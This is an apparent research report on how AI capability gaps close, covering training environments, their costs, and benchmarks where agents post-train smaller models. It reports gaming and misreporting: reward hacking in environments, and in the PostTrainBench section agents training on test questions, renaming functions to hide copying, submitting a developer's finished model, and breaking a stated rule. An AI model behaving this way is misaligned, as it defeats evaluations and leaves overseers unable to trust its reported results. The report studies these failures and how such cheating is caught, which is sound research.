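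### Research mathematics

Progress in mathematics was much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the correction probably raised scores somewhat. But it can't account for much of the change, because even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%.

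Developers trained models on mathematics directly. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, points to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. With Lean, a company can reward a model for every valid proof without paying a mathematician to read it. Lee adds that Lean turns mathematical reasoning into a kind of programming. Some skill may therefore have carried over from code to mathematics, although the small models in Li and colleagues' experiments got no such benefit.

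It is harder to say how much each cause contributed. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That explanation applies to all of the model's abilities, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in mathematics came from practice on mathematics and how much came from a better base model. Mathematics is good evidence that intensive training in a field with automatic checks can close a very large gap in little more than a year. It is much weaker evidence about fields that developers haven't trained for.

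### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation made ARC-AGI-3 to test that. It is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. R&D World reports that at the launch in March 2026, human testers could solve every game, but all the frontier models scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50%. According to the foundation, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

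Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different software around it. An adapter designed for OpenAI's models kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, so the model did not have to work out the game again each time. In a run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. Keeping the earlier reasoning therefore closed the final 37 points of the gap without further training.

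The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% must have come mostly from the models themselves, but the score doesn't show why they improved. Astra may have become better at learning a new game within a session, which is the kind of transfer Greenblatt expects. But a developer could also have built thousands of similar games and trained on them once the foundation had published examples.

Epoch AI got a very different result when it tested models on the card game Earthborne Rangers. People take two to four hours to play through the tested part once, and can take dozens to master it. Epoch gave each model the rulebook, a card database and a map, and had it play up to 30 times. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so a model could experiment in the early ones without lowering its score. Epoch also encouraged the models to take notes and learn from their mistakes.

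Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 barely improved with practice and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. This test measures learning on the job more directly than ARC-AGI-3 does, because the player has to draw lessons from many hours of earlier play. The result is evidence against the view that training in many environments had already produced good learners by early 2026. But these three models are older than Astra, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose very quickly between the two generations.

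The two games also differ in what a player has to learn. An ARC-AGI-3 game has a few hidden rules, and a wrong guess usually shows up within a few moves. In Earthborne Rangers, the rules are in the rulebook, and the hard part is strategy. A choice in the first hour may cause trouble in the third, and the player can't tell from the final score which choice caused it. Office work is often more like the card game in this respect.

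### Computer use and robots

The gap in using a computer through its screen has lasted longer than the gaps in digital games, even though, as Patel points out, it is easy to check whether the right item was ordered or the taxes were filed. In mid-2025, the best systems completed a little over 40% of the simple tasks in OSWorld, and later models that year did better. In June 2026, the full-completion rate on a newer test, OSWorld 2.0, was 20.6%, but its tasks are different, so the lower score doesn't mean that models got worse. OpenAI claimed in September that Astra set a new frontier in computer and browser use, but that compares Astra with other models and doesn't show that the gap with people has closed.

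OpenAI has said that it trained Deep Research on new browsing tasks, so domain-specific training played some part in AI's improvement at web research.

Robotics has both a gap that closed and one that lasted. Lee describes how the company Figure taught a robot to walk in 2025. Figure trained a simulated robot by reinforcement learning and collected what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours. The trained model then worked on a real robot without changes. This is a clear success for domain-specific training, although the account comes from Figure.

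Handling objects has been much harder. In a 2017 experiment that Lee discusses, a simulated hand that learned to hammer a nail purely by trial and error gripped the hammer awkwardly. The researchers got a better result by combining reinforcement learning with human demonstrations. Lee says handling objects is harder because a floor stays still and is easy to simulate, while a hammer moves in the hand, and small errors in the simulation can produce a technique that fails in reality.

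Robots can now learn to run, jump and dance in simulation, but Lee says the same approach doesn't work for folding a T-shirt or painting a wall. Learning to move around has evidently not taught robots to handle objects. Rapid progress in mathematics and programming hasn't closed the gap either, but this is a demanding test of transfer, since a model trained mostly on text gets little practice at controlling the force of a grip. The lack of transfer here doesn't show that skills can't spread between kinds of office work.

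### The gaps that people remember

Almost all of these histories depend on a benchmark, and developers tend to train for benchmarks. A new test becomes famous when the best models fail it, which gives developers a target, a way to measure whether their training works, and publicity if it does. Karpathy lists "benchmark pressure" among the things that shape a model, along with product priorities and economic incentives.

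The written summary of his talk, which he had an AI model draft, contains a rough formula for where models become unusually strong:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula is only a way of stating the idea. It does explain why AI can remain weak in a field where results are easy to check, because if any factor is close to zero, so is the product. For example, a computer can check a chess game perfectly, but better chess is worth little to an AI company's customers.

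Developers can also fix a famous failure without fixing the weakness behind it, so testing only that failure can make the gap look closed. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", and Karpathy says this has been patched. In April 2026 he gave a newer example, in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Leading models might recommend walking because it is so close, although the car has to get there too.

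Some gaps have no score, including failures of judgment in programming, one of AI's strongest fields. Karpathy tried to get models to simplify microGPT, his deliberately minimal program for training a language model, and they couldn't do it however often he asked. He also finds that their code often works but is bloated, repetitive and easy to break. In one of his own apps, an agent matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, so anyone who used two addresses might not have received what they had paid for. Karpathy suspects that training contains no good reward for elegant code, but sees no fundamental reason why companies couldn't add one.

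The famous cases could be misleading about how quickly gaps close. Suppose, for illustration, that models have 100 capability gaps, and that 20 of them have well-known benchmarks. If 16 of those 20 close within two years, but only 16 of the other 80 do, then 80% of the gaps with well-known benchmarks close in that time, compared with 32% of all gaps. Someone who looked only at those benchmarks would greatly overestimate how quickly a typical gap closes.

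This selection also distorts the evidence about why gaps close. Developers are most likely to train for gaps that have benchmarks, so domain-specific training will explain a disproportionate share of the recorded successes. If transfer closed a gap that nobody had measured, there would be no record of it. Users might notice that a model had become better at planning a school timetable, for example, but no one could say when it improved or by how much.

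The Remote Labor Index is less exposed to this problem because its tasks come from many kinds of real work. Its best score has also risen fast, but developers can train for a well-known set of freelance tasks too, and we can't tell from the scores whether they did.

In the table, a gap counts as closed when models reached the level named in the first column.

| Gap | Time to close | Likely route | Strength of evidence |
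|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at club level | Closed for one OpenAI model in 2023 | Chess games in pretraining | Fairly strong: OpenAI disclosed chess data, and rivals without a known equivalent played badly |
| Chess at grandmaster level, in general models | Still open in spring 2026 | Longer reasoning, perhaps with chess training | Moderate for reasoning, weak for training |
| Nearly full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 14 months | Direct training on mathematics with automatic checks | Moderate: the method is known, but the amount of training is not |
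| Nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 | About 6 months | Better models, then software that preserved their reasoning | Strong for the software, weak for what improved the models |
| Expert play at Earthborne Rangers | Still open when Epoch tested it | None yet; repeated play did not help | Moderate: one game and three models |
| Computer use at human level | Still open in June 2026 | Training on browsing and software tasks | Weak, except for OpenAI's statement about Deep Research |
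| Robot walking | Closed by 2025 | Training in simulation | Fairly strong, but Figure reported its own result |
| Robot handling of everyday objects | Still open in November 2026 | Human demonstrations and practice on real robots | Strong that simulation alone falls short, weak on what will work |
| Freelance projects at professional level | From 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, still open | Unknown | Weak on the cause |
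| Simple, elegant code | Still open in April 2026 | Possibly a reward for elegance | Weak: one expert's experience |

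## What domain-specific training takes, and where it is hard

In most cases where outsiders know why a gap closed, developers had trained models directly to close it. Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, describes this work as piecemeal and laborious. If a model lacks knowledge of an area of finance, researchers collect or generate a lot of text about it, remove poor and duplicate passages, and train on the rest. If the model can't carry out a task, such as using a web browser, they have to build RL environments to train it in, which takes even more work.

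AI companies keep most details of their training secret. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at these companies and the startups that supply them. Training environments for mathematics and programming came first, and office work is now one of the main areas of growth.

### Building an environment for one office task

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to turn a year of raw sales records into a spreadsheet of revenue by region. Engineers first build a copy of Excel, or put existing spreadsheet software in a container, a sealed package that can run in thousands of identical copies. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes how a small program then turns the model's commands, such as a click or some typed text, into actions in the software and returns the result. The engineers also add the material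 an employee would have, such as last year's report and emails from the finance director.

The next step is to write the tasks, and one copy of an office application can support hundreds of them. One task might be to calculate revenue by region, another to find the products whose sales fell most, and another might include records in the wrong currency that the model has to detect. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that task writers need knowledge of the field and a sense of what current models get wrong more than they need training in machine learning.

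The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If the model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model with a 2% success rate on a task has a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so another expert has to check by solving it without seeing the answer. Developers may still keep some tasks that the model never solves at first, because it can become able to learn from them later in the training run.

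The grader compares the finished spreadsheet with a correct version that an accountant prepared. It must accept every sound answer, including one that lists the regions in a different order, and reject wrong answers that look right. Models often find ways to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In this example, the model might find the accountant's version in a hidden folder and copy it. Models training on programming tasks have looked up the fix in later versions of the same code.

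Developers catch such tricks by running the model on the task, reading its high-scoring attempts, closing any loophole they find and repeating the process. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one said achieving it took many rounds. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, describes a similar routine. Mercor scores ten attempts at a task, then has people and AI reviewers check that the scores match what the task was meant to reward.

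During training, the model attempts each task dozens or hundreds of times. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, developers may replace the task with a harder one. They can also fine-tune a model on the successful attempts, which is useful when good attempts are easy to obtain but a reliable grader is not.

The developer also has to test the model on work from outside the environment, because higher scores in the copy don't prove that it can do the job. For example, the developer could give the model the real Excel and the records of a company whose files weren't used in training, then ask accountants whether they would accept the result. If the model does well in the copy and badly in this test, the copy is missing something important.

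Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, explains that an environment for banking websites has to cover almost every step a customer could take, because models trained this way tend to handle unfamiliar situations badly. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's work on environments, told him that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells environments, so it benefits if customers believe they need many.

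### What it costs and who builds it

Prices depend on how detailed the copy is and how much expert time each task takes:

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex application such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task from Mercor (more recent) | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
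| Computing power to train on one task | About $2,400 | Estimate by the environment builder Mechanize, in Barber and Denain |

At these prices, a detailed spreadsheet environment with 500 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $800,000 to build, and training on it would cost another $1.2 million in computing power. A large AI company can easily afford $2 million to improve at spreadsheets, but a thousand such environments would cost $2 billion, a significant expense even for the largest companies. Customers who want exclusive use of an environment pay four to five times as much for it.

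Programming tasks are cheaper to make because programmers have already done much of the work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from the code-sharing site GitHub. The project selected changes that programmers had accepted and that came with a clear description and new tests, then used a language model to write the installation instructions. It kept a task only if the change made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests. Nobody has a comparable archive for office work, because companies keep their spreadsheets private and don't attach tests to them.

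More than 35 startups build environments, according to Kourabi and Patel, and most have fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Larger data companies such as Mercor and Surge AI can quickly hire hundreds of specialists for a project. AI companies also build environments themselves, which keeps their training priorities secret and avoids paying a supplier's profit margin. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers. OpenAI buys from fewer but spends more, and had bought copies of hundreds of websites by January 2026.

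Total spending is uncertain. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *Feeding the machine*, an article from The Verge, gives a rough industry estimate of more than $10 billion for all training data in 2025, mostly from about five companies. Chinese companies also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* estimates that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with them, but this also covers other kinds of data.

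Mercor's figures suggest that spending has risen a lot since. When Foody spoke, the company's annualized revenue had doubled in roughly four months to about $2 billion. Its experts had worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, about as much as 5,000 full-time employees. Foody said some leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At the $2,000 he quoted per legal task, one such customer would pay $1.2 billion a year, more than half of Mercor's revenue. Either most tasks are much cheaper, then, or such orders are rare.

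Suppliers disagree with some observers about how long an environment stays useful. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, compare environments to games, which stay interesting as the players improve. The three founded Mechanize, which supplies environments, so they have a financial interest in this view. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* argues that environments lose value as models improve. Both could be right, since a copy of Excel can last for years while the tasks in it become too easy. After the first purchase, a developer may need to buy only new tasks.

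A developer who needs training material for a common kind of work may not have to wait for a custom project. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a sales catalogue, offers ready-made business environments and recordings of professionals using office software, delivered in weeks instead of quarters. For work that many companies want to automate, building the environment may no longer be the slowest step.

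### Three properties that make a field trainable

Spending on training brings faster progress in some fields than in others. Rapid progress requires results that can be verified and tasks that can be replayed, and Patel considers the two equally important. A thousand copies of a model can each practise on an identical copy of a program, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

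Replaying a task also helps a model learn from its mistakes. A candidate who wins an election can't rerun the campaign thousands of times with small changes to find out which speech or advertisement made the difference. The result may also take months or years to arrive. Current training methods need many attempts to learn, so Patel expects them to struggle with elections, court cases and building companies.

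Even when a task can be verified and replayed in simulation, training on it can prepare an AI poorly for reality. Lee calls the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics. The gap is small when a robot learns to walk and large when it learns to hammer a nail. Programming is closer to walking, because programming languages have exact rules, and code that works in training usually works elsewhere.

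Lee argues that training simulations for most office professions are hard to build because the work involves other people, who are almost impossible to simulate. A developer could train a sales model on a thousand identical artificial customers and check automatically whether each one buys. But if they were more easily swayed by flattery than real customers, the model would learn to flatter, and its sales would fall when it dealt with real people.

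The table applies these properties to five fields. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Field | Verifiable | Replayable | Realistic in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | High where tests cover the requirements, lower for good design | High | High |
| Spreadsheets | High for the figures, medium for the choice of analysis | High | High for the software, medium for a firm's untidy records |
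| Litigation | Medium for a legal memo, low for courtroom strategy | High for a memo, low for a trial | Medium for documents, low for judges and opponents |
| Sales | High, since the customer buys or doesn't | Low with real customers | Low |
| Running a business | Medium, since profit is measurable but slow and partly luck | Low | Low |

Sales results are at least as clear as those in programming, but a salesperson can make a first call to each customer only once, so verifiability isn't enough. A single profession can also contain both trainable and untrainable work. In litigation, a developer can build thousands of exercises in searching contracts for a liability clause, but not in deciding how to question a hostile witness. Direct training will therefore tend to fill gaps in parts of a job first.

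When Foody asks people what share of their tasks involves dealing with others, most say 60% or 70%. He guesses that only about 1% of AI tests measure this. If these informal figures are roughly right, even a complete set of application copies would miss much of office work. Mercor plans to add simulated co-workers, which would have to be realistic enough to avoid the problem with the artificial customers. But if Greenblatt is right about transfer, models could learn to deal with people by training in varied environments, even if none of them is very realistic.

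### Grading by written rubric

Developers have found partial ways around all three limits. If no program can check an answer, an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model then applies to each attempt. A simple rubric gives the score

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the criterion's weight. Suppose that a legal memo earns 5 points for the correct limit on a company's liability, 3 for the right statute and 2 for citing the right documents. A memo that gets everything but the limit right scores 50%. A model might also learn to list five possible limits and collect the points for the correct one, so the rubric has to demand a single answer.

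Mercor has published a legal environment in which it used rubrics. Lawyers from leading firms described a case based on their own work and planned its emails and files, which language models helped to write. One task is to calculate the maximum liability of an oil tanker company. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks using about $500,000 of computing power. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and it also improved on related tests that don't include such files.

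This is a large gain for the money, but the trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the time. Mercor sells the method and reported the result itself. An independent test would compare the rubric scores with the judgements of practising lawyers who read the model's memos without knowing which were written before training and which after.

Rubrics still depend on experts, because models often can't detect their own mistakes. Foody says that when a leading model writes criteria for its own weaknesses, it may get about half of them wrong, which makes the scores useless for training. A weaker model can learn from a stronger one's criteria, but this doesn't help the strongest model improve.

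A rubric also scores a document without measuring whether it works in practice. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a good lawyer ultimately has to win in court. An expert can write down what a good argument usually contains, but an argument that meets those criteria may still fail to persuade a particular judge.

### Copied applications and data from real use

Copies of applications let a model retry the same computer task, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies are too buggy to be useful for training. OpenAI had hundreds of website copies available, yet the gap in computer use was still open in June 2026. Patel expects much faster progress once AI systems can write accurate copies themselves. Those copies still wouldn't simulate the people who use the software.

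Owners of popular software have an advantage here. Google makes document, spreadsheet and email software, and can see how hundreds of millions of people use it. Other developers have to form partnerships or build copies of the software, and some owners resist. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

Data from deployment, meaning a model's work for real customers, has no sim-to-real gap. Customers' requests also show what people need and where the model fails. Patel considers this the most valuable data AI companies have and complains that they waste most of it. He estimates that companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve customers, and says this work currently does little to improve their models.

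The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf show that this approach can work. Kourabi and Patel credit user data with letting the tools' makers train competitive models without the resources of a leading AI company. Programming suits the method because users soon accept or reject a suggestion and the code can be run again. In a lawsuit, the verdict may come years after a model gives its advice, and a law firm may not let anyone train on its clients' files. Deployment gives developers realistic data, but often with only one attempt per case and a result that is late or confidential.

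Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that simulation can never be enough. They say the world is far more complex than any simulator, so models must keep learning from their own experience, and they have founded a company to build such models. If they are right, developers could use training environments to close the gaps in spreadsheet work and much of programming, but would need continual learning for sales and management.

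### Expert data or computing power

Patel and Greenblatt disagree about what limits domain-specific training. In their interview, Patel argued that AI has improved since GPT-3 largely because a data industry worth tens of billions of dollars has turned experts' judgement into environments and worked examples. He thinks developers in 2022 would have found it very hard to make GPT-3.5 good at programming without human experts. Besiroglu and colleagues go further, saying that experts' unwritten knowledge is now the bottleneck. They want full-time specialists to spend months on an environment, instead of contractors writing one task at a time.

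Greenblatt thinks environments improved after 2024 mainly because developers learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI systems did much of the building. He thinks going without the last two doublings of expert data would have done little harm. Patel pointed to the high price Google was reportedly willing to pay for Mechanize. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes the deal as a proposed licence and hiring agreement. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data, so if spending reflects importance, as Patel's argument assumes, computing power must matter more.

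The ratio is only a guess, and the published figures fall on both sides of it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast that OpenAI will spend $500 million on training data in 2026. Barber and Denain cite a projection that it will spend about $19 billion on research computing that year, 38 times as much. But if five companies spent about $10 billion on data in 2025, they averaged $2 billion each, and OpenAI spent only about five times that on research computing that year. The estimates probably define "training data" differently.

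Patel replied that oil accounts for only about 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. A simple model shows when this objection matters. Suppose that

progress = *C*ᵃ · *D*ᵇ, where *a* + *b* = 1

*C* is computing power and *D* is expert data, and companies can buy any amount of either at a fixed price. They make the most progress by spending on computing power and data in the ratio *a* to *b*. If that ratio is 20 to 1, *b* is 1/21, and cutting the data to a quarter would reduce progress by only about 6%. At 10 to 1, the loss would be about 12%. This supports Greenblatt's claim.

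But the model assumes that companies can always buy more data, while Patel thinks that data is harder to scale up than computing power. If he is right, low spending on data partly reflects a shortage of good data and understates how valuable that data is. The formula also allows computing power to replace almost any amount of data. But in a field such as corporate law, where a developer may have no tasks or graders, the first thousand tasks could be essential even if the last ten thousand add little.

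The ratio of data costs to computing costs can be very different for a single gap. At $2,000 each, the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's legal experiment would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing power. An AI company's total includes the enormous cost of pretraining and experiments, which benefit every field. For a developer adding one field to an existing model, expert data may be the main expense.

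Barber and Denain's interviewees gave an answer somewhere between the two. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. Developers have to make sure, for instance, that the experts aren't asking a language model to write the tasks. Better methods could remove much of this difficulty, as Greenblatt would expect, but more money alone might not.

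Greenblatt suggested an experiment that could help settle the question. One team would train a model with today's methods, ordinary internet data and very little help from experts. Another would use the methods of 2024 and as many experts as it wanted. Greenblatt expects the first model to do quite well. The test would have to cover fields such as law and sales as well as programming to be informative about capability gaps, because the internet contains far more ready-made programming tasks than legal or sales tasks.

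### Why more spending need not speed up progress

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt argued that better environments had probably driven a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025. Further improvements to environments would therefore help continue that trend, and without them progress would slow. He was disputing the view that companies had so far trained on poor environments, and that the boom in environments would suddenly make AI improve much faster by supplying good ones.

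He didn't think money was the obstacle. He calculated that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He estimated the computing cost of training on a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000, so it could make sense to spend a similar amount on the task itself. But companies that spend more on environments usually spend less on something else nearly as useful, so they gain only the difference.

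Greenblatt allowed for exceptions, including a breakthrough in how environments are made, or AI systems that build their own environments. He expected the effect of AI-built environments to grow gradually. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. Nobody has published how much of the speedup came from AI building environments.

His argument is about the overall pace of progress, mainly in software, so individual fields can still improve suddenly. If a company moved a hundred specialists from mathematics to accounting, its next model could be much better at accounting while its average improvement stayed the same. Companies may already be shifting effort away from mathematics. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said these tasks are easy to make but don't transfer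 as well to other abilities.

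## Tests of AI systems that train other models

Human experts and engineers still do much of the work of building training for a new field. If AI systems took it over, they would have to do five things for each weakness in a model:

1. Find the weakness and its cause.
2. Collect or create training data.
3. Build a grader that scores the model's attempts.
4. Run the training.
5. Check that the improvement is real and hasn't damaged other abilities.

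Researchers have mostly tested AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves) on collecting data and running the training. In most of these tests, people choose the weakness to be trained away and supply the grader that decides the final score.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, one test to improve it on, and ten hours with one H100, a processor widely used for AI training. The agents got no starting code, data or settings, but they could search the web and use any training method. The rules forbade them to train on the test questions, change the scoring software or submit a different model. Another AI model checked for cheating, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

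The four base models came from Alibaba, Google and Hugging Face and had 1.7 billion to 4 billion weights. The seven tests covered competition mathematics (AIME), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), creative writing (ArenaHard), medical conversations (HealthBench) and function calling (BFCL), in which a model has to write a correct command to another program.

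In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval. Before this training, the model solved none of a sample of 20 problems. The agent found a public collection of programming examples and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, was 38% complete when it timed out after nearly six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file that stopped the trained model from loading, and reached 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. Access to Opus 4.5 cost $4.62 for the whole job, and ten hours on an H100 cost at most about $30.

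To combine the seven tests into one score, Rank and colleagues give test *i* a weight proportional to

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (*d*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

where *b*ᵢ is the average score of the untrained base models and *d*ᵢ is that of the versions their developers released after full post-training. With these weights, closing the whole distance between the two adds about 6.2 points to the combined score, whichever test it happens on.

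Claude Opus 4.6 did best in March 2026, with a combined score of 23.2. The base models scored 7.5 and the developers' versions scored 51.1, so Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between them. About a third of its gain came from function calling.

Answer format probably accounts for part of this improvement, and it also distorted the transfer experiments with small models. On GPQA, for example, the base models scored 8.5%, although random guessing would give 25%. When the researchers changed the prompt format and added a few worked examples, the base models' combined score rose to 18.1 without any training. Opus 4.6 beat that by only 5 points. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach scores of around 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going much further would take reinforcement learning, imitation of stronger models or new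 methods.

### Where agents won and how they cheated

In three cases, a model trained by an agent scored higher than the version its developer had released. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. In the third case, an agent-trained Gemma-3-4B scored 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for Google's version, but a two-point lead on 448 questions could easily be chance.

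The function-calling results are impressive because the developers' versions took thousands of GPU hours to train. However, the developers were building general assistants, while the agents had to improve only one score. PostTrainBench doesn't measure how the training affected a model's other abilities. Epoch AI describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence. The score does cover many separate jobs, but no agent had to produce a broadly capable model.

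Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues' AI judge flagged 23 cases among one group of agents, including 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the entire GPQA benchmark as training data and repeated it ten times. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training examples and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to notice. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train Qwen3-1.7B and submitted Alibaba's finished version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted in one run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service, then did so about four and a half hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its context.

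GPT-5.1 Codex Max had also repeatedly trained models on questions from the function-calling test, which are stored online in a folder labelled "train". The judge should have given such runs the base score. The 89% result therefore presumably passed its check, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss cases.

One of the flagged methods is very close to what an engineer would legitimately do to fill a gap. Opus 4.6 identified the function-calling questions its model got wrong and generated training data for exactly those failures. This becomes cheating when the failures come from the test that will measure the result. An automated system therefore needs one set of tasks for finding weaknesses and a separate, hidden set for checking the improvement.

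### Progress since March

Scores rose quickly during 2026. A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the machine learning conference ICML, reported a score of 27.9 for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from Alibaba and several Chinese universities and institutes, reported 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both with ordinary coding tools. The paper's own system, also called TrainExplorer, scored 39.0, which closed 72% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions.

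| Test | Base model | Base model with worked examples | Opus 4.6 (March) | TrainExplorer (November) | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
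| Medical conversations | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Combined | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The later gains are hard to attribute to answer format. In March, the models Opus 4.6 trained did no better on four of the seven tests than the base models given worked examples. By November, the models TrainExplorer trained beat the base models given worked examples on every test, with wide margins in programming and grade-school mathematics. They were still far behind the developers' versions in competition mathematics and creative writing.

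Part of TrainExplorer's score came from a better way of choosing and testing training methods. Agents tend to start with a familiar method and adjust only its details, and they often change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. TrainExplorer first consults a library of more than 300 research papers to list possible methods, then changes one part of the training at a time and records the effect. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 7.3 points higher with TrainExplorer than with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool. In a smaller test on one base model, removing the library lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5, and allowing several changes at once lowered it to 34.2.

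Written procedures can also help. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gave agents explicit steps for data preparation, training and evaluation. In TrainExplorer's comparison, GPT-5.4 scores 19.0 with ordinary tools and 26.9 with these procedures. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so it probably understates what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

Extra time seems to matter less. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and many other agents finished well before the ten-hour limit. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before ten.

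### Turning published research into training tasks

PostTrainBench provides little evidence of how well agents build graders. Every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning, which needed no grader during training. Only Claude agents also used reinforcement learning, and they rewarded simple matches with a known answer. Another test, Agent² RL-Bench, covers building graders by requiring agents to design, debug and run reinforcement learning within a fixed budget.

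*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes RSI-Craft, a system that automatically builds tasks and their graders. The system searched three years of papers from leading AI conferences and a public collection of AI tests, and an agent picked out 547 candidates that came with usable data or a test that could be run. For each one, an agent found the data, worked out how to score an answer, installed the required software and confirmed that the scoring program ran. This produced 315 working tasks, which automatic filters reduced to 281.

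Gao and colleagues trained models to train other models, using 281 tasks that each ask an agent to improve a model at something, from answering medical questions to following instructions. Strong models attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept 324 sessions in which the agent had worked sensibly and the model it was training had measurably improved. They fine-tuned two open Qwen models on those sessions. The larger, with 35 billion weights, rose from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 under the same conditions. A few months earlier, *AutoTrainess* had tested a Qwen model of the same size as an agent and found that it performed poorly.

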